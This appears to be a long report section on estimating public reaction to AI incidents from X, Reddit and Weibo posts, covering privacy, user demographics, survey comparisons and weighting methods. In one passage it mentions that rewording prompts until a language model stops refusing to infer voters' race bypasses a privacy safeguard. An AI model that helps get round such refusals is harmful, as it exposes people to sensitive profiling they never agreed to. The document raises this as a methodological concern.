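People who complain publicly about a robotaxi have not agreed to let anyone work out their race, age or job. Even the compulsory location labels are disputed. In *The legal attribution of IP location and platform liability review*, Yan (2022) argues that a user's displayed location is personal information under Chinese law. On this view, platforms should ask for consent before displaying it and keep serving users who refuse.

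Labelling people with inferred traits can harm them whether or not the labels are correct. A monitoring company could give officials a list of accounts labelled "taxi driver, Hubei, hostile to robotaxis". Drivers on the list might face pressure over a legitimate complaint, and so might someone who had only joked about driving a taxi.

Removing names only partly protects the people who posted. Yang and Xu replaced usernames with random codes, kept locations at the provincial level and restricted access to the data. Wei and colleagues released a random 10% of their comments with only topic and sentiment labels, and argue that provinces are too large to identify anyone. That is reasonable for a province alone, but combining it with other details could single out one person, such as the only female illustrator in Qinghai who posted about Apollo Go on a given day. Searching for the exact wording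 of a public comment may also reveal its author.

Some language models refuse to infer sensitive traits, which protects people but makes the remaining data less representative. In the North Carolina test, Haiku explicitly refused to guess the race of 21% of voters, and one wording of the prompt led it to refuse for 99% of names. Rewording the prompt until the model complies produces more labels but bypasses a privacy safeguard.

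Asking a sample of users for their age or job and for permission to study their posts is less intrusive than inferring these traits, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Analysts who infer traits can delete the individual labels after calculating the totals, and publish results only for groups that meet a minimum size. A minimum of 100 accounts, for example, would make individuals harder to identify and would also exclude a province with only 20 posts.

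## Do platform users represent the wider public?

Even if an analyst found every post about a robotaxi crash and labelled each one correctly, the posts might not reflect public opinion. Many people have no account on the platform, most people with accounts write nothing about the crash, and those who do write may not post what they think.

### Who uses X and Reddit

In the first half of 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,511 American adults which platforms they ever use. About 18% used X and 25% used Reddit. In 2021 the figures were 23% for X and 18% for Reddit, though Pew has changed how it runs the survey since then. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) listed Reddit among the growing platforms, but Reddit's share barely changed over the following year.

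| Group of US adults, 2026 | Use X | Use Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 40% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 20% | 35% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 17% | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% | 6% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
| Women | 14% | 23% |
| High school or less | 14% | 12% |
| College graduates | 22% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 20% | 20% |
| Democrats and leaners | 19% | 32% |

Graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who left education after high school or earlier. This matters because much of the evidence on frontier AI comes from Reddit. Someone whose job involves writing or programming has more reason to care about a new model than someone who drives a lorry, and is also more likely to use Reddit.

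The makeup of a platform's users also changes. Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that American Twitter users were more likely to be Democrats than the general public. By 2026, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use X, so still correcting for a surplus of Democrats would introduce an error.

### Three counts of Weibo's users

Weibo had 551 million monthly users and 254 million daily users in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's news report on the company's quarterly results, *微博发布2026年Q3财报* (2026). If each monthly user were a different person living in China, they would make up about 39% of the population. But one person can run several accounts, and companies and bots have accounts too.

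Surveys give lower figures, and they disagree with each other. *Surveying Internet Users in China* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025) compares two 2018 estimates of Weibo use. For the China Internet Survey, interviewers visited randomly selected places and questioned 3,144 people aged 18 to 65. Among those who used the internet, 21% had used Weibo in the previous three months. The China Network Information Center, a government agency, put Weibo's share of internet users at 42%.

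Part of the gap arises because the agency counts everyone aged six or over, including teenagers, who are among Weibo's keenest users. Both percentages are also shares of internet users, who made up 71% of the survey's population but 56% of the agency's. As a share of everyone, Weibo users are about 15% in the survey and 24% in the official figures, so the official figure is about 1.6 times as high rather than twice.

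The questions also differed. The survey's interviewers showed people a list of ten platforms, while the agency groups its statistics by function, such as instant messaging or online news. The agency interviews people by telephone and doesn't publish its sample size or response rate, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference matters. Stockmann and Luo conclude that the agency overestimated Weibo use. Their survey is the better guide, but it is eight years old, and they know of no comparable national survey since.

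Weibo gives advertisers estimates of how many users of a given age, sex and location they could reach. Qian, Hexel and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic inequalities in digital spaces in China*, collected these estimates for 335 prefectures and similar areas in December 2022. They found that 40% of daily users were between 14 and 25, and that few people over 40 used the site. Among users aged 15 to 19, there were about three women for every man.

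Women were a clear majority of users. The paper reports their share as 64%, but its ratio of 69 men to 100 women implies 59%. The advertising platform adds some uncertainty because it guesses the age and sex of some users from their interests and the accounts they follow. It also gives no exact figure for groups smaller than 2,000, so many of the older groups have no usable count.

Weibo use was higher in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Internet access probably explains little of this, since 66% of rural people and 73% of urban people were online in the 2018 survey. Qian and colleagues suggest that education matters because Weibo is mostly text. Rural people who go online mainly to watch short videos may never use it.

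### Who posts

People who post about AI can differ sharply from a platform's other users. In the nine-year study of Weibo posts about self-driving cars, 63% of the individual users were men, although about 60% of Weibo users are women. If both figures are right, men were about two and a half times as likely as women to post about the subject. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two studies that cover different periods and determined users' sex in different ways.

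Men may also reach more readers. ChinaFile's *The Men Are Louder* describes a study of over a million Weibo messages about a New Year television gala. More than 60% of the users were women, but men were almost twice as likely to have at least 5,000 followers. Weighting posts by follower count would therefore give men's opinions extra weight.

Random samples of accounts show that few are active. Bolsover (2018), in *Slacktivist USA and Authoritarian China*, found 15,972 Weibo accounts in 2014 by trying random identification numbers, much as Fu and Chau had done two years earlier. Only 1,057 of them, or 7%, were active, meaning that they were public, gave a location in mainland China and had posted in the past month. Ordinary users owned 98% of these active accounts. On Twitter in the United States, about a fifth of active accounts belonged to the state, businesses, or political and cultural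 elites. Giving every Twitter account equal weight would therefore still mix these groups' views with the public's.

Activity was just as uneven among Americans on Twitter. In 2019, Pew Research Center found that the most prolific 10% of adult users wrote 80% of the tweets. In the summer of 2021, it found that the most active 25% wrote 97%, so an average user in that group tweeted about 97 times as often as an average user outside it. Pew's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* gives medians of 65 tweets a month for the active quarter and none for everyone else. These figures predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022, so the exact shares on X may now differ. But Zollo, Di Marco and Cinelli (2026), who studied likes and comments as well as posts on several platforms, also describe a small group of users who account for most of the activity.

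Many Reddit users comment on a subject only once. In an older study, Pew Research Center found that six in ten of the almost 100,000 users who named a presidential candidate over three months did so in only one comment.

One experiment suggests why people stay quiet. According to *Study Finds A Small Minority Dominates Online Political Debates* (2025), a brief news summary, researchers put 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political topics over four weeks. Although all of them had joined a study about discussion, 189 never posted, and a handful of the others wrote most of the 5,819 comments. Silent participants found the discussions more toxic than active participants did, and payments of up to $40 barely increased participation. If arguments about AI put people off in the same way, trackers will mostly record the views of people who tolerate hostile discussions.

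### The same people in a survey and on Twitter

To find out whether people's posts reveal what they think, researchers need both their posts and their survey answers. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) used both in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*. The survey answers came from a series of American surveys, each with about 20,000 respondents, that ran from April 2020 to February 2021. At the end, respondents could volunteer their Twitter username, and 14% did.

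This gave the researchers 15,160 valid accounts, of which 7,943 had ever tweeted. A keyword search of those tweets found 3,323 people who had tweeted about Donald Trump and the election, 2,668 about lockdowns, 1,816 about masks and 1,338 about vaccines. So in the middle of a pandemic, the search found tweets about vaccines from fewer than one in ten of the 15,160 account holders.

The researchers used the survey answers to classify each person as for, against or neutral:

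| Subject | For | Against | Neutral | Who counted as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 32% | 60% | 8% | Unsure how they would vote or had voted |
| Masks | 66% | 15% | 18% | Gave answers that fitted neither side |
| Lockdowns | 60% | 3% | 37% | Neither strongly approved nor strongly disapproved overall |
| Vaccines | 43% | 14% | 44% | Anything between "extremely likely" and "extremely unlikely" to get one |

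For each subject, the researchers selected similar numbers of people from each of the three camps, and similar numbers of frequent, moderate and occasional tweeters within each camp. They took one tweet per person on each subject, for a total of 1,372 tweets from 1,129 people. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets. For each tweet, two of them judged whether its author was for, against or neutral without seeing the survey answers, and a third settled disagreements. Both also rated their confidence, and the comparison with the survey left out any tweet that either was "not at all" confident about.

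The labellers correctly identified almost everyone who opposed Trump, supported masks or vaccines, or felt strongly for or against lockdowns. When they labelled someone as for Trump or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, the label matched the person's survey answer more than 90% of the time, excluding people who gave neutral answers.

The labellers made more mistakes in the other direction. About 30% of the people they labelled as supporting masks or vaccines had opposed them in the survey, and about 25% of those they labelled as opposing Trump had supported him. These error rates would be lower in an ordinary collection of tweets, because the researchers deliberately included as many opponents of masks as supporters. If the labellers recognised every supporter, a 30% error rate means they mistook about 43% of opponents for supporters. With the survey's actual mix of 66% for and 15% against,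 only about 9% of the people labelled as supporters would be opponents, though the labellers would still miss the same share of opponents.

The labellers did worst with people who had been neutral in the survey, correctly identifying almost none of them on any of the four subjects.

### Why the tweets and answers differed

Some people probably made up their minds between the survey and the tweet. Most of the survey answers about masks came from May and June 2020, when the official advice was still changing, but most of the tweets came from July onwards, after masks had become a partisan issue. In many of the vaccine tweets, people announced that they had just been vaccinated, and some of them had earlier said in the survey that they wouldn't be.

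Timing can't fully explain the mismatch, because two survey answers from the same person matched more often than an answer and a tweet did, however long the interval. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people avoid posting some opinions. When a person's tweet and answer disagreed, the tweet nearly always appeared more liberal, and Twitter was a left-leaning platform at the time. A Trump supporter who expected hostile replies might have tweeted about something else.

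A tweet and a survey question can also concern different things. Many tweets about lockdowns came from parents exhausted by teaching their children at home, and plenty of those parents still thought the lockdowns were necessary. For the 61% of lockdown tweets where neither labeller was very confident, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.40. Tweets about AI would be similarly hard to label when people complain about a chatbot's refusals but support strict safety rules.

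The study's design made the neutral result more extreme. Labellers had to guess an author's position even from weak evidence, and they used "neutral" mainly for tweets that gave no sign of one. They were rarely confident in their neutral labels, so many of those tweets dropped out of the comparison. The survey categories were also broad. Someone "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated counted as neutral, and a labeller who read that person's tweet as mildly favourable was arguably right. But a typical tracker has the same weakness, since it also classifies posts one at a time, without asking the author about their doubts.

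### How undecided people disappear

The public will look more divided than it is if undecided people rarely post and trackers assign them to a side when they do. Suppose 10,000 people have heard about a robotaxi crash. People with a firm view are four times as likely to post as those without one, and the tracker splits the undecided posters evenly between the two sides.

| Opinion of robotaxis | People | Share who post | Posters | Posters as the tracker labels them |
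|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 2,000 | 4% | 80 | 105 |
| Undecided | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 0 |
| Against | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 145 |

Half the public is undecided, but the tracker shows 42% for, 58% against and nobody in between. If 1,000 undecided people then turn against robotaxis, public opposition rises ten points, from 30% to 40%, while the tracker shows a rise of six points, from 58% to 64%. Most opponents who become unsure stop posting.

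Joseph and colleagues conclude that Twitter may be a bad place to observe individuals changing their minds, because people seem to tweet once they have decided. Surveys can reach people while they are still deciding. This undecided group could be large after an AI incident, when few people know what went wrong.

### Tweets and polls about the same events

Platform users can be more positive than the public about one event and more negative about another. Mitchell and Hitlin of Pew Research Center compared Twitter's reaction to eight political events with national polls in *Twitter Reaction to Events Often at Odds with Overall Public Opinion* (2013). When a court struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage, 46% of the Twitter discussion was positive and 8% negative. In a poll of people who had heard about the ruling, 33% were pleased and 44% were disappointed or angry. Yet the reaction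 to Barack Obama's 2012 State of the Union address was more negative on Twitter than among the public. An analyst who used the court ruling to correct for Twitter's liberal lean would have made the estimate of public reaction to the speech less accurate.

Polls and social media posts about AI often measure different things, even when they seem to agree. In a Pew poll from June 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, about one in ten were more excited, and 38% felt both equally. Rahimzadeh and colleagues' study of Reddit also found more negative posts than positive ones, 38% to 20%. But the Reddit posts judged particular models, and a subscriber who is angry about a usage limit may still be excited about AI. The posts also came mostly from people interested enough to join a forum about those models, and someone who avoids chatbots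 out of worry has little reason to visit r/ChatGPT.

The neutral figures aren't comparable either. In the Reddit study, 42% of posts were neutral, close to the 38% of poll respondents with evenly balanced feelings. But the neutral posts include product announcements and questions about how to use a model, which don't show whether the people who posted them have mixed feelings.

A poll that asked people about AI and which platforms they use would show how far X and Reddit users differ from everyone else. Polls could also help measure the reaction to an incident that happened while interviews were under way. Pew's 2026 survey of platform use, for instance, ran for more than four months. If a survey like that included a question about robotaxis and a fatal crash happened halfway through, analysts could compare the answers from before and after. With Pew's sample size and margin of error, the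 measured change would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. Analysts would also have to check that early and late respondents were similar, since the late group may include more people who are hard to reach.

### Weighting users to match the public

If analysts know who their users are, they can correct for some of the differences by poststratification. The estimate for the public is:

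estimate = sum of (group's share of the public × group's negative rate).

The example below uses Pew's figures for Reddit use by age, approximate population shares, and invented rates of negative sentiment about an imaginary chatbot scandal.

| Age | Share of US adults | Use Reddit | Share of Reddit users | Negative about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 20% | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| 30 to 49 | 33% | 35% | 46% | 35% |
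| 50 to 64 | 24% | 18% | 17% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 6% | 5% | 55% |

If users of all ages are equally likely to post, 36% of posters are negative. Weighting each age group by its share of the public raises this to 41%, because older people are more critical in this example and Reddit has few of them. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. A sample of 400 posters would include about 22 people aged 65 or over. Their negative rate would have a margin of error of 21 points and would receive almost a quarter of the weight in the overall estimate.

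The problem gets worse as analysts add more traits. Four age groups, two sexes, two levels of education and 50 states make 800 groups, and many would contain nobody. Multilevel modelling deals with this by borrowing information from similar groups. A simplified version of the calculation for one group is:

group estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × rate the model predicts, where w = n ÷ (n + k).

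Here n is the number of posters in the group. The model estimates k from the data, and k is larger when groups tend to resemble each other. Suppose k is 16 and the sample includes four Oregon women over 65 with college degrees, all of whom reacted negatively. The model predicts a 50% negative rate for this group from the posts of other women, graduates, older people and Oregonians. The weight w is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.20, so the estimate is 0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 50% = 60%. With 144 such women, w would be 0.90, and the estimate would depend mostly on their own posts. The analyst then weights each of the 800 group estimates by that group's share of the population.

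Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, applied this method to tweets from the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They had crowd workers and language models read users' profiles and tweets and record each user's likely age, sex, income, voting intention and other characteristics. They divided the electorate into 117,844 groups by state, sex, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote. One group, for example, was the estimated 198 or so Black men in Alabama who were aged 55 to 64, had no degree, had a household income of $50,000 to $75,000 and had voted Republican in 2016.

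The resulting estimates for each state were about as accurate as those of the polling aggregator FiveThirtyEight and those from the same kind of model fitted to an expensive, high-quality survey. This is the best evidence that analysts can turn unrepresentative posts into good estimates of public opinion. But it covers only one election, and the researchers published the method almost three years after the result was known. A forecast published in advance would be a stricter test.

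Elections are also an unusually favourable subject. A person's last vote is a strong predictor of their next one, and official results show how many people voted each way in every state. There is no comparable official record of attitudes to AI, such as how many people in each state distrusted chatbots last year.

### When critics are more likely to post

Poststratification assumes that, within each group, people who post hold the same opinions as people who don't. Statisticians call this ignorability, because it lets them ignore how people entered the sample. The assumption is often implausible after an AI incident, because anger is a common reason for posting.

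Suppose that 200 of 1,000 women in their thirties in Ohio are critical of a robotaxi company. If 10% of the critics post about it and 2% of the others do, the tracker finds 20 critical posters and 16 others, so 56% of posters are critical in a group where the true share is 20%. If critics are five times as likely to post in every group, weighting by age, sex or region can't correct this, because it changes how much each group counts towards the total but not the inflated rate within each group.

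Cerina and Duch call this problem online selection and correct for it in their model. In simulations, the corrected model did about as well as random sampling in many situations. The basic idea is to undo the difference in posting rates. In the Ohio group, the odds of a poster being critical are 20 to 16, or 1.25. Dividing by five, the ratio of the two posting rates, gives 0.25, which is one critic for every four other people, or 20%.

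Posts alone can't show that critics are five times as likely to post as others, because the same 56% share of critical posters could come from a group in which 56% of people are critical and everyone is equally likely to post. Researchers could estimate the ratio by surveying people about both their opinions and whether they have posted. They would then need to update it, because an incident can change who posts. Suppose a crash makes critics ten times as likely to post as others, while the share of people who are critical stays at 20%. The tracker will find 40 critical posters and 16 others. Dividing those odds by the old ratio of five gives an estimate of 33% critical, a rise of 13 points that didn't happen.

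### What posts offer that surveys don't

The most obvious advantage of posts over polls is speed. A pollster has to write questions and find respondents after an incident, and by then people may have forgotten what they first thought. Posts are timestamped, so analysts can reconstruct the first few hours of reaction months later.

Posts also reveal concerns that a pollster might not think to ask about. Before August 2025, few survey writers would have included a question about grieving for a discontinued chatbot, yet this grief was a major theme of the protest over GPT-4o. Such posts show that the feeling exists and how people describe it, so pollsters can then ask a representative sample about it in words that people use.

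In China, some questions are hard to ask in any survey. Foreign researchers must work with an approved Chinese institution and get official permission, and interviews in Tibet and Xinjiang are usually impossible. Stockmann and Luo recount having to tone down the China Internet Survey twice when the political climate changed. In their privacy questions, they asked whether people rejected, deleted or blocked things online, and they had to cut the number of negative items. Since 2021, rules on sending data abroad have made such projects even harder. Online surveys are a poor replacement because only 3% of internet users in the 2018 survey had taken part in online surveys or similar paid work, and those who had were younger, richer and better educated than other users.

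People may also hide their opinions when asked, which political scientists call preference falsification. Survey researchers can reduce it by asking why "other people" might be careful about expressing political opinions, or by using a list experiment. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with, while the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I distrust the local government." If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but the interviewer never learns who they are. Researchers using this method have found that Chinese respondents misreport their trust in government. Fear may not have been the main reason, at least before 2013, since people also conceal views when they expect disapproval or find the question intrusive.

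People who post on Weibo don't face an interviewer, but they still face pressure to conform because their posts are public, their employers may read them, and the police can trace them. Critics of the authorities may use coded phrases such as "checking the water meter", which refers to a visit from the police. Someone who distrusts a robotaxi company backed by the local government might therefore give an interviewer a polite answer, post a joke about water meters, or post nothing.
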